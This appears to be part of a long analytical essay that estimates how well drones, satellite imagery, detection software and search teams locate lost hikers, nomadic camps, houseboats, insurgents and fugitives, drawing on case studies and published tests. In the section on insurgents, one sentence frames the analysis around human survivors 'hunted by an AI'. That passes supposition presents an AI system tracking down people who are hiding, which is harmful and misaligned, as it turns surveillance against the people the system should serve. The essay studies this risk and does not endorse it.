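The same report describes nine earlier tests in Italy. Drones saved no time on a glacier. In easier, wooded country, a team with a drone took as long as a team without one, but it could halve the effort by ruling out ground from the air. For a systematic search of a large region, ruling out ground might be more useful than saving three minutes.

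Drones do better when objects lie in plain view on small plots. In *UAV-assisted real-time evidence detection in outdoor crime scene investigations*, a drone found 79 of 80 objects and a team on foot found 70. The largest plot was 30 by 85 metres, so the searchers could cover all of it in minutes.

The review *Drone Applications for Emergency and Urgent Care* cites three studies in which rescuers with drones reached victims sooner. Other differences between the teams, besides the drone's camera, can contribute to such results. *The potential use of unmanned aircraft systems (drones)* (2018) describes a simulated search for an unconscious victim on snow in which the drone team had a snowmobile, while the comparison team searched and travelled on foot.

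### Searches that found nobody in time

Kaden Sites went turkey hunting in Colorado in April 2026 and did not return. Outdoor Life's *Search for Missing Colorado Turkey Hunter Enters Sixth Day* reports that searchers used drones, helicopters, aeroplanes and dogs, and had logged 2,743 miles (4,414 kilometres) of track by the fifth day. According to CBS News' *Body of missing Colorado hunter found near Tabaguache Creek*, the search covered about 20 square miles (52 km²). Volunteers found his body more than a week after he disappeared, 2.4 kilometres from his truck.

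These numbers allow a rough use of the formula. There were 85 kilometres of track per square kilometre, so the probability of detection by the fifth day would have been:

- 57 percent with a sweep width of 10 metres
- 82 percent with 20 metres
- 98.6 percent with 50 metres

The search failed, so the average sweep width was probably well below 50 metres, or much of the track covered ground already searched. Searchers on foot would have had a narrow sweep width in brush, particularly when looking for somewho could not answer their shouts.

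In May 2026, Jason Coughran disappeared near Lake Tahoe as a storm brought snow and rain. Nearly 200 people searched about 60,000 acres (243 km²), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Authorities draw down massive search for missing Tahoe hiker presumed dead* (2026). They also used drones and mobile phone data, CBS News' *Search in Lake Tahoe wilderness for hiker missing since Memorial Day* reports, but had not found him when the sheriff's office called off the search. A deputy told the Los Angeles Times that searchers would have found somebody who was "up and able to attract attention". This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the search without knowing where Coughran was.

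An 11-day search with thermal drones, army dogs and local guides failed to find a hiker missing on a Philippine mountain range (Gallardo, 2026, *Search fails to find missing hiker in Bukidnon*). The surrounding park covers 358 km².

A search can fail because it is done badly or because it is in the wrong place. Jonathan House disappeared in Oregon in March 2025 after crashing his truck. Teams with dogs and drones searched for him several times but found his remains only a year later, in the area where he was last seen. They had to cut through the undergrowth with chainsaws (Bull, 2026, *Lane County officials say search for missing man concludes with discovery*).

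Allan Sloan left his truck in the snow in Idaho in December 2021. The following spring, officials discovered that trail cameras had photographed him more than 16 kilometres away, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Human remains found near Waha identified as Allan Sloan*. A circle of that radius covers over 800 km², while one reaching the place where Sites died covers 18 km². Searchers found no trace of Sloan even with the photographs, and a man collecting antlers later came across his remains.

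### Software that scans drone pictures

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on a trail in Japan in April 2023. Drone teams collected 98.9 gigabytes of photographs and video in about three weeks. Manzini and Murphy took two frames from each second of video, combined them with the photographs to get 18,759 images, and ran two programs on them (*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, 2023).

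The first program looked for unusual colours. It flagged something in almost every image, so the researchers ignored clusters of unusual pixels smaller than 209 pixels and kept only images with one to four clusters. People looked through all 5,234 remaining images and found nothing worth reporting to the search team. The filter may have removed real clues. If each pixel covered an area 3 centimetres across, 209 pixels would cover about 0.19 m², more than the visible part of someone mostly under a bush.

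The second program was a neural network trained to recognise people in aerial photographs. Its final version flagged 1,377 images. After reviewing these and the images flagged by an earlier version, the researchers passed four to the search team, but none led to Wu-Murad.

In a standard test after the search ended, the final version found 91 percent of people, and 83 percent of its detections were correct. On the pictures from Japan, it had often labelled branches and rocks as people and failed to recognise members of the search team. The missed searchers are better evidence of poor recall than the failure to find Wu-Murad, who may not have been in any of the pictures. Manzini and Murphy think the test pictures were too easy because they often show people in bright, clean clothes, standing in the open and even holding drone controllers, whereas missing people are often muddy and under cover.

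*Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) identified only three real searches that had used software to detect people in drone images. One of them succeeded, in Poland in 2021. Newer models may well do better, but the volunteers at Weitefeld outperformed the detectors on pictures from 2025. Better software also couldn't find people the pictures don't show. In Japan, dense trees forced drone pilots to fly below the treetops, where a camera covers little ground.

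### Why published rescues mislead

Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue* describes how a drone found a climber alive on an icy cliff after 36 hours. In 2018, a DJI director counted at least 160 people rescued by drones, according to EENA's *Drones help search and rescue teams find victims faster, new study shows*. Drone makers and rescue teams have good reason to publicise the people they save, and neither the story nor the total shows how often drones fail.

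Suppose drones take part in 100 searches and find 20 people. If the teams publish 15 of the successes and five of the failures, the published success rate will be 75 percent instead of 20 percent. Ground teams would also have found some of the 20 people without a drone, as they located most of the suits in the 2018 trial.

Police records avoid some of this bias, but they may still omit the number of searches. Norwegian police drones found six people during the trial period, or 0.11 per pilot per year, and 63 people in 2023, or 0.88 per pilot. Nilsen calls the link between this increase and the new search patterns anecdotal, because the police had also acquired better cameras, chosen pilots by aptitude tests and begun flying farther from the operator. Demand for drones was also growing. Finding 63 people would be an excellent result from 100 searches, but a success rate of only about 6 percent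 from 1,000.

The failures described above are also a biased sample, because newspapers cover long, unsuccessful searches more than those that find the person quickly. They show how searches can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

The records used to plan searches are also biased toward people who are easier to find. Rescuers use a database of more than 50,000 incidents to draw circles around the person's last known location. The circles show the distances within which searchers found 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent of similar people. Norwegian teams start with the smallest circle, then follow paths and streams, and check cabins and campsites. This works because most lost people stay fairly close to their last known location and near such features. However, the database has no distances for people who were never found, so the circles may be too small for the hardest cases.

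Most lost people also want rescuers to find them, and they can increase the searchers' sweep width by walking into a clearing, waving a jacket or lighting a fire. Someone who avoids searchers reduces the sweep width.

### From one hiker to an unlocated group

Without a last known point, the search area is much larger and the chance of finding the person is much lower. The 20 kilometres of track that give a 63 percent chance over 1 km² give a 1 percent chance over 100 km². To reach a coverage of 1 over a forest of 6 million km², drones with a sweep width of 50 metres would have to fly 120 million kilometres, which would take 6.7 million hours at 5 metres a second. Drones are a poor way to search a continent for single people, even with good cameras.

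A village is easier to find than one person because its sweep width is far larger. If an aeroplane crew could reliably see a village with gardens within a kilometre on either side, the sweep width would be 2 kilometres. The same coverage would take 3 million kilometres of flying, or 15,000 hours at 200 kilometres an hour. Ten aeroplanes flying eight hours a day could do it in about six months.

A group without gardens falls between these cases. If ten people are scattered independently over an area searched at a coverage of 0.1, the chance of finding a particular person is 10 percent, but the chance of finding at least one is 63 percent. This advantage disappears if all ten are under the same roof. Living people also cut wood, light fires and wear paths, whereas Sites, House and Sloan left little to see once they had died.

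Rescuers usually stop searching after days or weeks, when they no longer expect to find anyone alive. Someone with years to search could therefore succeed more often than rescuers do, except when looking for a camp that stays under thick canopy.

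## Nomads on land and at sea

Rescuers start searching where somebody last saw the missing person, but herding families may have no fixed home to start from because they move camp when the grass or water runs out. Wild, Glowacki and colleagues (2019), in *Making Pastoralists Count*, cite estimates of 50 million to 217.5 million mobile herders worldwide. The range is wide because censuses start from fixed households and miss many people who move.

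Any map of nomadic herders' camps soon goes out of date. Searchers may still be able to follow the herders by photographing the same land repeatedly, especially because most live in dry, open country rather than under forest canopy like the foragers of Amazonia.

### A camp that stands for 20 days

If a family camps in one place for 20 days, Sentinel-2, which passes every five days, has four chances to photograph the camp. If each pass independently has a 50 percent chance of clear skies, the chance of at least one clear picture is 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 94 percent. A single clear picture a year, taken on a random day, has only a 20 in 365 chance of falling within the stay.

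| Pictures | Half of passes clear | One pass in ten clear |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| Every 5 days | 94% | 34% |
| One clear picture a year | 5.5% | 5.5% |

A camp that appears in several pictures can still disappear when software combines them. To remove clouds, mapmakers often take each pixel's median value over a season or a year. Of about 36 clear Sentinel-2 pictures in a year, two would show the camp and 34 would show empty ground, so the median would show empty ground. TEMPO's rule for buildings that appear in only one quarter would also delete the camp.

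A map that kept every camp would instead show too many. A family that moved every 20 days would leave about 18 camps a year, and 17 of them would be empty at any moment. A searcher needs the newest one. If passes came every five days and half were clear, the latest clear picture would show the family's current camp on about 65 percent of days. Daily passes would raise this to over 90 percent.

A family that has just moved is often still in the same region. Herders in the Gobi of south-western Mongolia move about nine times a year, and their most distant camps are 70 to 125 kilometres apart. A circle 125 kilometres across covers about 12,000 km², well under one percent of what Vantor's fleet can photograph in a day at 30-centimetre resolution. Finding the camp would still depend on software or an analyst recognising it in a clear picture.

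### Cattle pens on a Kenyan ranch

Vrieling, Fava and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of temporary livestock enclosures in Kenya from multi-temporal PlanetScope imagery*, tested whether frequent satellite images can be used to track sites that people occupy for only a few days. They worked at Kapiti, a 128 km² research ranch in southern Kenya where staff keep cattle overnight in round pens 15 to 25 metres across. Each pen holds 100 to 150 adult animals. Staff move the pens every three to five days in the wet season and every 10 to 14 days in the dry season.

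Cattle trample the grass and cover the ground with dung, so the pen usually reflects less near-infrared light than the grass around it. The team searched more than two years of PlanetScope pictures for this change:

1. Software measures the average near-infrared brightness of a square 9 metres wide and subtracts it from the average for a square 213 metres wide around it. This cancels most of the differences between Planet's many cameras.
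2. It looks for a rise in the result that lasts through several pictures, because the shadow of a passing cloud affects only one.
3. It records the start of the rise as the date when the pen appeared.

The researchers used GPS collars on four cows, half-metre satellite images and a field visit to compile a list of 107 pens to test against. They used about 1,000 random points to represent empty ground. A detection counted only if its date was within 30 days of the true date.

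| Empty points wrongly flagged | Pens found |
|---|---|
| 7% | 95% |
| 3% | 86% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 0% | 26% |

Vrieling and colleagues preferred the setting with 1 percent false alarms, because pens take up very little of the ranch. If the ranch is divided into 20-metre squares, a 7 percent rate would produce about 23,000 false alarms. Recall would probably be a little lower elsewhere, because the team chose its settings by trying 109,824 combinations on the same pens it used to measure recall.

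Rain made the pens much easier to detect. At the stricter setting, the software found 81 percent of pens when more than 100 millimetres of rain had fallen, counting from 30 days before the cattle arrived, and 42 percent when less had fallen. Wet, trampled dung stands out against green grass, but in the dry season the dung forms a paler crust. The cattle stayed longest in the dry season, so the pens in use for the most days were harder to detect. Wet weather also caused false alarms along dirt roads and around pools.

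The bare patch can last from a few weeks to several years after the cattle leave. This gives a searcher more time to notice the pen, but makes it harder to tell whether anyone is still there. The software could not determine when the cattle had left, but it could show which way they moved. One series of pens moved south-east between February and May 2020, then back the other way on the far side of a road.

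This is good evidence that monitoring from above can follow large herds. It is weaker evidence that it can follow families with a few goats, who would leave fainter traces. The pens at Kapiti also belonged to a research station rather than to nomads.

### Herders' settlements in Ethiopia and Kenya

Sharper images show the camp itself as well as the marks it leaves on the ground. Wild and colleagues used them to plan a health survey of the Nyangatom, about 25,000 herders who live near Ethiopia's border with South Sudan. The team marked 225 settlements containing 3,099 huts on a satellite image taken in April 2017 with half-metre pixels. They searched more than 5,000 km² in about six hours, using a wall of 35 screens.

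The settlements had a distinctive shape, with a ring of livestock pens around a cluster of huts. Animals keep down the plants inside, so the team took thick vegetation to mean that people had left, much as the analysts in Borno did with overgrown courtyards. They then selected 25 settlements for interviews, within four months of the image:

- 20 were inhabited
- two were empty, though scouts had found people there the week before
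- two had been empty for longer
- one could not be located, probably because its coordinates were wrong

The image was therefore a reliable guide to where people were, but two camps emptied in the few days between the scouts' visit and the interviews. The survey did not measure what share of all settlements had been marked, because nobody searched the land between the marked ones for others. The figures imply about eight people per hut, but this is weak evidence that huts were missed, because some Nyangatom live in a market town and the population figure comes from an older census.

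In *Leveraging deep learning models to increase the representation of nomadic pastoralists*, Liu, Maples and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of search. They trained neural networks on pictures of 128-metre-wide squares of land, including 695 pictures of inhabited settlements in Ethiopia's Omo Valley. They also blurred the pictures to imitate coarser satellite images. The table gives the precision when the program's threshold was low enough to find 95 percent of the settlements.

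| Resolution | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.97 |
| 2 m | 0.97 |
| 3 m | 0.84 |
| 5 m | 0.73 |
| 10 m | 0.55 |

About one test picture in 19 contained a settlement, a much larger share than in a real landscape. When the team ran the program over 5,400 km² of the valley, precision fell to 0.71 with half-metre pixels and 0.61 with 3-metre pixels. The program still reduced about 300,000 pictures to some 1,100 for a person to check. The run took 24 hours on one graphics processor.

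The recall figure is less reliable than the speed figure. The researchers identified every settlement in the test from satellite images and could not check them on the ground, so the test left out any camp that does not look like one from above. The main test also left out abandoned settlements, which look much more like inhabited ones than like empty bush. When the team included them in a second test, in Samburu County, Kenya, precision at 95 percent recall fell from 0.95 to 0.74.

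Liu and colleagues also found that settlements tend to be near roads and rivers. Giving a program the distance to the nearest waterway raised its precision from 0.77 to 0.91. The higher precision helps a vaccination team, but relying on distance to water could make the program less likely to flag a family camping far from any mapped river.

### What coarser images and single animals show

Large cattle camps are visible even on free satellite images. *Predicting cattle camp locations in South Sudan from Sentinel 2 satellite imagery*, from the Data Science Campus of Britain's Office for National Statistics, describes dry-season camps where several owners keep their herds together overnight near water. The camps cover one to four hectares, or 100 to 400 Sentinel-2 pixels, and appear as round, bare patches that are often brighter than the land around them.

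The project's first program classified each pixel by its colour and misclassified the edges of dry riverbeds as camps. A neural network that also used shape made fewer such mistakes. It was trained on 156 camps that people had marked on the same type of image, so the test could not count camps too small or faint to see at 10-metre resolution. The image was also a median of two months of pictures, so a camp that stood for only 20 of those 60 days would probably not have appeared in it. The office did not publish its full map, because cattle raiders could have used it.

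*Conducting epidemiological studies on snakebite in nomadic populations* describes a survey in Samburu in which researchers merged one month of Sentinel-2 images, marked everything that looked like a household, and used the marks to choose whom to interview. Families there live in homesteads of low, round houses made of sticks and mud.

Gers, the round felt tents of Mongolia, are easier to make out in sharper images. *Poverty mapping in Mongolia with AI-based Ger detection reveals urban slums persist* (2024) used images of Ulaanbaatar with pixels about 40 centimetres wide, so a ger 6 metres across fills about 180 pixels. The researchers had no record of where the gers stood, so they outlined 7,305 by hand to train a network. A pale tent on summer grass should stand out at least as well as one in a crowded city district, but a test in the capital does not measure what share of herders' camps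 the network would find on the steppe.

A searcher could also look for the nomads' livestock. Ocholla, Heiskanen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards monitoring livestock using satellite imagery*, tested detectors on satellite images of three Kenyan landscapes with pixels of 30 to 40 centimetres. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.85 in open grassland, 0.67 in the savanna at Kapiti and 0.55 in bushland. As with the houses in a village, detecting one animal is enough to find a herd. However, zebra and wildebeest also graze at Kapiti, so a group of animals does not always mean that herders are nearby.

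### Camps that local people already knew

Health workers in a campaign against river blindness in Cameroon looked for semi-nomadic camps in an area where savanna meets forest (Nditanchou, Dixon and colleagues, 2023, *Ivermectin and doxycycline treatments against Onchocerciasis*). They first asked chiefs, volunteers and the inhabitants of each camp they reached. Then they searched satellite images for possible camps that nobody had mentioned, and used a phone app to navigate to them.

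Workers found 62 camps, 58 through local people and four more through the images. Because they used the images to fill gaps, the images may have shown more than those four. *Leaving no one behind*, a review of health programmes for mobile people, summarises a separate report on satellite mapping of nomads' camps in Cameroon. More than 75 percent of the probable camps on the images turned out to be real, but the images missed eight camps that local guides knew. The review does not give the total needed to calculate recall.

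A list of camps is also a poor guide to who lives in them. When Nditanchou and colleagues returned eight months after treatment ended, the arrivals, departures and deaths since their first count added up to 47 percent of the original population. The two counts recorded 862 different people. A capture-recapture estimate, which infers the total from the overlap between two counts, put the population at 1,180. If that is right, the teams never met about a quarter of the population. The method usually assumes that nobody arrives or leaves between counts, so this movement may have made the estimate too high.

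### Families who live on boats

The Bajau of the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia and the Moken of coastal Myanmar and Thailand traditionally spent much of their lives on boats. Many now live in houses on stilts or on the shore. A stilt village stays in one place, so a satellite can photograph it like any other village, although a building map that masks out water may omit it. Boats leave behind no gardens, paths or trampled ground for a satellite to detect.

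Vessel surveys are the closest large test of how well sea nomads can be found, but they concentrate on fishing boats and merchant ships. None of the surveys described below measured how many Bajau or Moken houseboats it could find, so the evidence on detecting sea nomads is indirect.

The first difficulty is that the boats are small. A wooden houseboat 8 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 16 m², which is about a sixth of a Sentinel-1 or Sentinel-2 pixel, two PlanetScope pixels, or 180 pixels at a resolution of 30 centimetres. A bright boat on dark, calm water sometimes stands out even when it is smaller than a pixel. But wind makes the water brighter on radar, whitecaps can look like boats in optical images, and wood reflects radar less than metal does. No single length therefore guarantees that a satellite will detect a boat.

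Movement makes boats even harder to find. A boat that travels 20 kilometres a day could be anywhere within 120 kilometres of its last known position by the time Sentinel-1 returns six days later. In open sea, that is an area of 45,000 km², and other boats will have entered it. But families need fresh water and shelter from storms, so a searcher could concentrate on islands and protected bays.

### Vessels that broadcast no position

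Many ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter, which broadcasts their position by radio. Researchers call a vessel "dark" if it does not broadcast, either because its transmitter is switched off or it never had to carry one. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) describes how the monitoring service Skylight looks for dark vessels. Software detects vessels in radar, optical and night-light images, then matches the detections to AIS positions so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Any unmatched detection may be a dark vessel.

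The share of dark vessels depends heavily on the type of boat. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) gives these estimates for the bay:

- all vessels: 16 percent dark
- vessels other than fishing boats: 9 percent
- fishing boats: 87 percent

For the Baltic Sea and the Skagerrak strait, *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025) gives the share of dark vessels as 21 percent. The figure comes from a worldwide comparison of satellite images and AIS by Paolo and colleagues, which has no data right beside the shore, where small boats are common. Both estimates leave out boats that are too small to detect in the images and absent from the AIS record, so the true share of dark vessels must be higher if there are many such boats.

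Training software to find dark vessels is difficult for a related reason. If researchers label boats in radar images only where AIS shows one, the software learns mostly from boats that broadcast. *xView3-SAR* (2022) presents a collection of labelled radar images that also includes boats without AIS. At 1,400 gigapixels, the collection is more than a hundred times as large as the next largest of its kind. Even so, people often cannot tell from a radar image how long a vessel is or whether it is fishing.

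Large ships clearly cannot hide well by switching off their AIS transmitters. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compared a radar measure of activity at Russian ports with AIS records. After the European embargo on Russian oil in December 2022, the activity recorded by AIS fell relative to the radar measure, which is consistent with tankers switching off their transmitters while they continued to load. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) reports a test in which a satellite monitored vessels by comparing images on board. But a tanker 250 metres long and 40 metres wide covers more than 600 times the area of the houseboat.

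Sharp optical pictures would be a better way to look for small wooden boats. The coasts of Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia total roughly 100,000 kilometres, and a strip of sea 10 kilometres wide along all of them would cover about 1 million km². Vantor's fleet could photograph that area at 30-centimetre resolution in seven hours, if there were no cloud and the satellites could follow the coast efficiently. The pictures would show most houseboats anchored in the open, among a far larger number of ordinary fishing boats. An awning or cooking gear on deck might suggest that a family lives aboard, but an analyst would often need to see the same boat again to be sure.

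## People who hid from aircraft: insurgents, holdouts and fugitives

Insurgents and fugitives know that somebody is looking for them, as survivors hunted by an AI would, whereas nomads move to find grass, water or fish, and few have reason to avoid a camera. Military histories, official reports and newspapers record how long insurgents and fugitives stayed hidden and what ended their concealment, though the records are more complete for some cases than others.

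### Guerrillas in Malaya

Communist guerrillas fought the British authorities in Malaya, and later the independent government, from 1948 to 1960. The publisher's summary of *Air Power in the Malayan Emergency* (Prince Books), a history of the air campaign, says there were fewer than 10,000 guerrillas in a country the size of England and Wales, 80 percent of which was dense jungle.

In 1955 the air search was equivalent to keeping five Auster light aircraft over the jungle during every hour of daylight, or about 22,000 flying hours a year. At 130 kilometres an hour, the crews would have flown 2.8 million kilometres over about 105,000 km² of jungle. By the formula that rescuers use, if the flights were spread at random, anything with a sweep width of 100 metres would have had a 93 percent chance of being seen during the year. Crews could notice gardens from much farther away, and aircraft sprayed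 some of them with poison. But a camp under closed canopy could have a sweep width close to zero, in which case more flying would hardly have helped.

Ground patrols also found more camps than people. According to an account published by the Old Cranwellians, former cadets of the RAF's college, squadrons of the RAF Regiment (Malaya) usually spent six weeks at a time in the jungle. In four years in two states, the regiment killed 12 guerrillas, captured 28 and found more than 100 camps and supply dumps.

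Arditti (2015) questions the view, which he says most observers hold, that the government owed its success to the police intelligence service, Special Branch, and that air photography made little difference. The two contributions are hard to separate, because an informer could tell the crews where to look and a photograph could show whether the informer was right. The authorities also moved about half a million rural people into guarded villages and controlled their food, which cut many guerrillas off from the civilians who had been feeding them.

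### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South through Laos, along a network of roads and paths called the Ho Chi Minh Trail. By 1965, about 6,000 porters and 80,000 labourers worked on the trail, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail*. Observers at one mountain pass counted 2,294 trucks between December 1964 and May 1965, or about 13 a day. American commanders therefore knew that the trail existed and roughly where it ran. Moving trucks were much harder to find, because darkness, jungle and bad weather hid them from aircraft.

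The US Air Force responded with Igloo White, a system that went into service in late 1967. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Igloo White* describes its three parts:

1. Aircraft dropped sensors along the trail, some of which recorded sound and others vibrations in the ground.
2. An aircraft circling overhead picked up their radio signals and passed them on.
3. A surveillance centre received the data, and its staff used computers to work out what was moving and where.

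If two sensors a kilometre apart detected a convoy three minutes apart, the convoy was moving at 20 kilometres an hour, and the staff could predict when it would reach a given point. Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number of sensors dropped along the trail at 20,000.

The system led to some real finds. In December 1970, its sensors detected heavy traffic near the deserted village of Ban Bak in Laos, and pilots then found a large supply depot there. Air strikes destroyed about 46 trucks over ten days.

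The Air Force's totals are much less reliable. A 1971 US Senate staff report noted that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in the previous year than American diplomats believed North Vietnam had. Crews attacking at night could seldom check what they had hit. The sensors also gave false alarms, because thunder, animals and bombs make noise and shake the ground too. The "people sniffer", a device carried by helicopter, detected chemicals given off by human bodies, but animals and fires could also set it off.

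*The War against Trucks*, a history of the campaign, warns that a method that succeeded brilliantly in tests may fail in combat. The same caution applies to most tests of remote sensing. For instance, the volunteers whom thermal cameras found under trees in Austria were lying still and not trying to hide.

### The search for Joseph Kony

Joseph Kony founded the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) in Uganda in the 1980s, and its fighters have killed and abducted tens of thousands of people. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest in 2005. In October 2011, President Obama authorised sending about 100 American troops to help African armies search for him. The group was operating across roughly 425,000 km², according to the US Army history *Preface to A Team Approach* (Tracy, 2020).

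The searchers had far better instruments than their predecessors in Malaya. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2014 that manned and unmanned aircraft were gathering intelligence for the mission. Some could intercept radio signals, and others carried a lidar designed to see through dense vegetation. The details are secret, so outsiders don't know how much of the forest the lidar covered. At the speed of the archaeological survey in Honduras, scanning the whole area once would take about 92,000 hours.

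Six months after the deployment began, American commanders said they had been unable to find Kony's trail. They told reporters that his 200 or so fighters had split into small bands and that he had long ago banned radios and mobile phones (Bangor Daily News' *Where's Joseph Kony?* (2012)). DW reports that a man described as the group's top radio operator surrendered around the end of the mission in 2017, so the ban either had exceptions or did not last.

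Many reports from people on the ground were wrong. Villagers tended to blame the LRA for any banditry, and an American captain said that some did so because they knew his forces would respond. On the same day in April 2012, one Ugandan army colonel placed Kony about 120 kilometres from the American camp at Obo, in the Central African Republic, and another placed him several hundred kilometres away in Sudan.

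US officials suspected that the second colonel had political reasons for blaming Sudan, but he was probably closer to the truth. *The LRA's Final Chapter* (2025), by Invisible Children, an American organization that has campaigned against Kony since 2004, says that his group operated mostly in Sudanese-controlled territory from 2010 but often crossed the border. Traders in a Sudanese market town dealt with members of the group whom an international search could not locate. Records cited in Small Arms Survey's *LRA in Kafia Kingi* (2013) list the food that members sold there, including 16 bags of dried hippopotamus meat.

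### Finding the camp but not the man

Troops also arrived too late at places they had correctly identified. A press report reposted as *Kony 2013* describes a raid on an LRA camp in the Congolese jungle. The soldiers found the camp empty, then lost the group after a day's chase with tracking dogs and a drone carrying an infrared camera. Air & Space Forces Magazine considered the shortage of transport a serious problem. Uganda provided most of the troops but had only three working transport helicopters in 2013.

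The most useful information came from people who had left the group. Many were children who did not know place names, so they described a camp by a bees' nest or a river crossing by a pile of bones. According to *Inside the Green Berets' Hunt for Wanted Warlord Joseph Kony* (Bishop, 2017), American intelligence officers matched these descriptions to locations and built a map. Patrols then looked for fresh tracks at the crossings and campsites on the map.

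The United States ended the mission in 2017. AFRICOM's *U.S. forces transition counter-LRA mission to broader security and stability activities*, an announcement by the American military command for Africa, said that the LRA had shrunk from nearly 2,000 fighters to fewer than 100. This comparison makes the mission look more effective than it was, because the larger number is from an earlier period. The commanders themselves estimated that the group had about 200 fighters in 2012, and Tracy puts the number at several hundred when the mission began. Tracy credits much of the decline to messages that encouraged fighters to defect.

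The command also announced the capture of four of the five main LRA leaders, but at least one of these cases is disputed. HeraldNet's *US military opens a new front in the hunt for African warlord* reports that a rebel group in the Central African Republic claimed to have captured the commander Dominic Ongwen and asked for the $5 million reward. American officials described him as a defector who had surrendered, and neither account involves a sensor.

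The search had cost the United States about $800 million, according to DW, but it was never a top priority. *Department of State Response to the Lord's Resistance Army* (2018), an internal US State Department history declassified in November 2026, says the mission depended on the president's personal interest and had no dedicated funding. The mission became impossible to sustain when a new administration took office.

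Later events confirm that finding Kony was only part of the difficulty. The Citizen's *Joseph Kony*, an analysis based on interviews with former fighters and others, says that intelligence services knew where he was as recently as 2022 and 2023 but did not reliably act, and that he bought warnings and protection from other armed groups. In April 2024, forces allied with the Central African army attacked a trading settlement he used, soon after taking custody of 14 people who had escaped from him. The Ugandan army destroyed three of his camps that August, but neither operation caught him.

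Joseph Kony's group, the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), now has fewer than 100 members. Most are women and children, and perhaps 12 to 20 are fighters. The group lives by farming and trade. Pulse Uganda's *Uganda welcomes back Kony wives and children* reports that attackers struck a camp again in 2026, and that eight of Kony's wives and 13 children escaped. Kony was still wanted in September, when allAfrica's *Centrafrique* (2026) reported that 13 children were missing after a raid attributed to the LRA.

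Another raid shows that outsiders can miss a group's movements when they are not watching for them. In early 2023, a small team from the group walked more than 480 kilometres into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and abducted 44 children and youths. Invisible Children says that neither local people nor international observers could identify the raiders at first. Firm evidence emerged in April 2024, when captives began to escape and described where the raiders had taken them.

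### Isolated holdouts

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, reached the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders not to surrender. After American troops landed in early 1945, he retreated into the hills with three other soldiers and stayed there until March 1974. One of the three left in 1949 and gave himself up. Searchers or police shot the other two in 1954 and 1972.

Lubang is only about 25 kilometres long and 10 kilometres wide, and its inhabitants knew the soldiers were there because the soldiers stole rice, killed cattle and shot at people. Aircraft dropped leaflets saying the war was over, and later letters and photographs from the men's families, but Onoda took them for tricks. After the last of his companions died, large Japanese search parties failed to find him. In February 1974 a young traveller, Norio Suzuki, went alone to look for him, and Onoda approached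 Suzuki at his camp. Onoda surrendered the following month, when his former commander came to the island and read him an order to stop fighting.

Another Japanese soldier, Teruo Nakamura, hid on the Indonesian island of Morotai from 1944 to 1974. From 1956 he lived alone beside a fenced garden measuring about 20 by 30 metres. A pilot happened to notice his hut in 1974, and Indonesian soldiers went to fetch him.

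A garden also revealed the Lykovs, a Russian family of Old Believers, a religious minority that the state had long persecuted. The family of four fled into the Siberian forest in 1936 after a Communist patrol shot the father's brother, and two more children were born there. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Russian Family Lived Alone in the Siberian Wilderness for 40 Years*, they lived more than 240 kilometres from the nearest settlement, and the authorities had no record of anyone in the district.

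In 1978, a helicopter crew looking for somewhere to land a party of geologists saw a clearing on a mountainside with long, dark furrows. The crew made several passes before concluding that it was a garden. The geologists walked there and found a path, a log laid across a stream, a store of dried potatoes and finally a hut with bark, poles and planks heaped against its walls. The geologists' leader said she would hardly have believed anyone lived in the hut if it hadn't had a tiny window.

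By then, American spy satellites had photographed most of the Soviet Union, and some of the images showed details about 2 metres across. The Lykovs' garden may well be on that film, but the analysts were looking for missiles and airfields. No search for the family is on record after 1936, so their 42 years alone are weak evidence that they could have avoided a searcher, though they are good evidence that people can go unnoticed in a large forest.

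### Fugitives from the police

Eric Rudolph, an American who bombed the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and three other places, disappeared into the forests of western North Carolina after his last attack in January 1998. Up to 200 federal agents searched for him with dogs and with helicopters carrying thermal cameras, and the FBI offered a reward of $1 million. He lived partly on food taken from farms and rubbish bins. In May 2003, a police officer on a routine night patrol noticed him behind a grocery shop in Murphy and arrested him without at first knowing who he was.

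In December 2021, Tom Phillips took his three children into the bush in New Zealand's Waikato region, defying a custody order. Police searched from the air and on the ground and offered an NZ$80,000 reward. Pig hunters met and filmed the family in October 2024, but the search that followed did not find them.

Police believed other people were helping Phillips, who was also wanted for robbery. In September 2025, somebody reported a break-in at a farm supply shop during the night. Phillips shot an officer who tried to stop him, and police shot him dead. One of the children was with him and gave information that helped police find the other two at a campsite in dense bush later that day.

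### Group size and the need for food

The table lists what ended each concealment, as far as the records show.

| Case | Time hidden | People | Search | Food | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malayan guerrillas | Up to 12 years | Under 10,000 | Daily flights, patrols | Civilians, gardens | Mostly informers, surrenders and food control |
| Ho Chi Minh Trail, Laos | Existence never secret | Tens of thousands | 20,000 sensors, air strikes | Supplied by North Vietnam | Sensors found convoys; the trail stayed open |
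| Kony's group | Since 2011, when the US search began | About 200 fighters, later under 100 people | African armies, US aircraft and advisers | Farming, trade, looting | Defections shrank the group; Kony still free |
| Onoda | 29 years | 4, then 1 | Leaflets, search parties | Theft, wild plants | A traveller he chose to meet |
| Nakamura | 30 years | 1 from 1956 | No continuous search | Garden | A pilot saw his hut by chance |
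| Lykovs | 42 years | 4 to 6 | None known | Garden, some hunting | A helicopter crew saw their garden by chance |
| Rudolph | 5 years | 1 | Up to 200 agents, helicopters | Theft, wild food | A routine police patrol |
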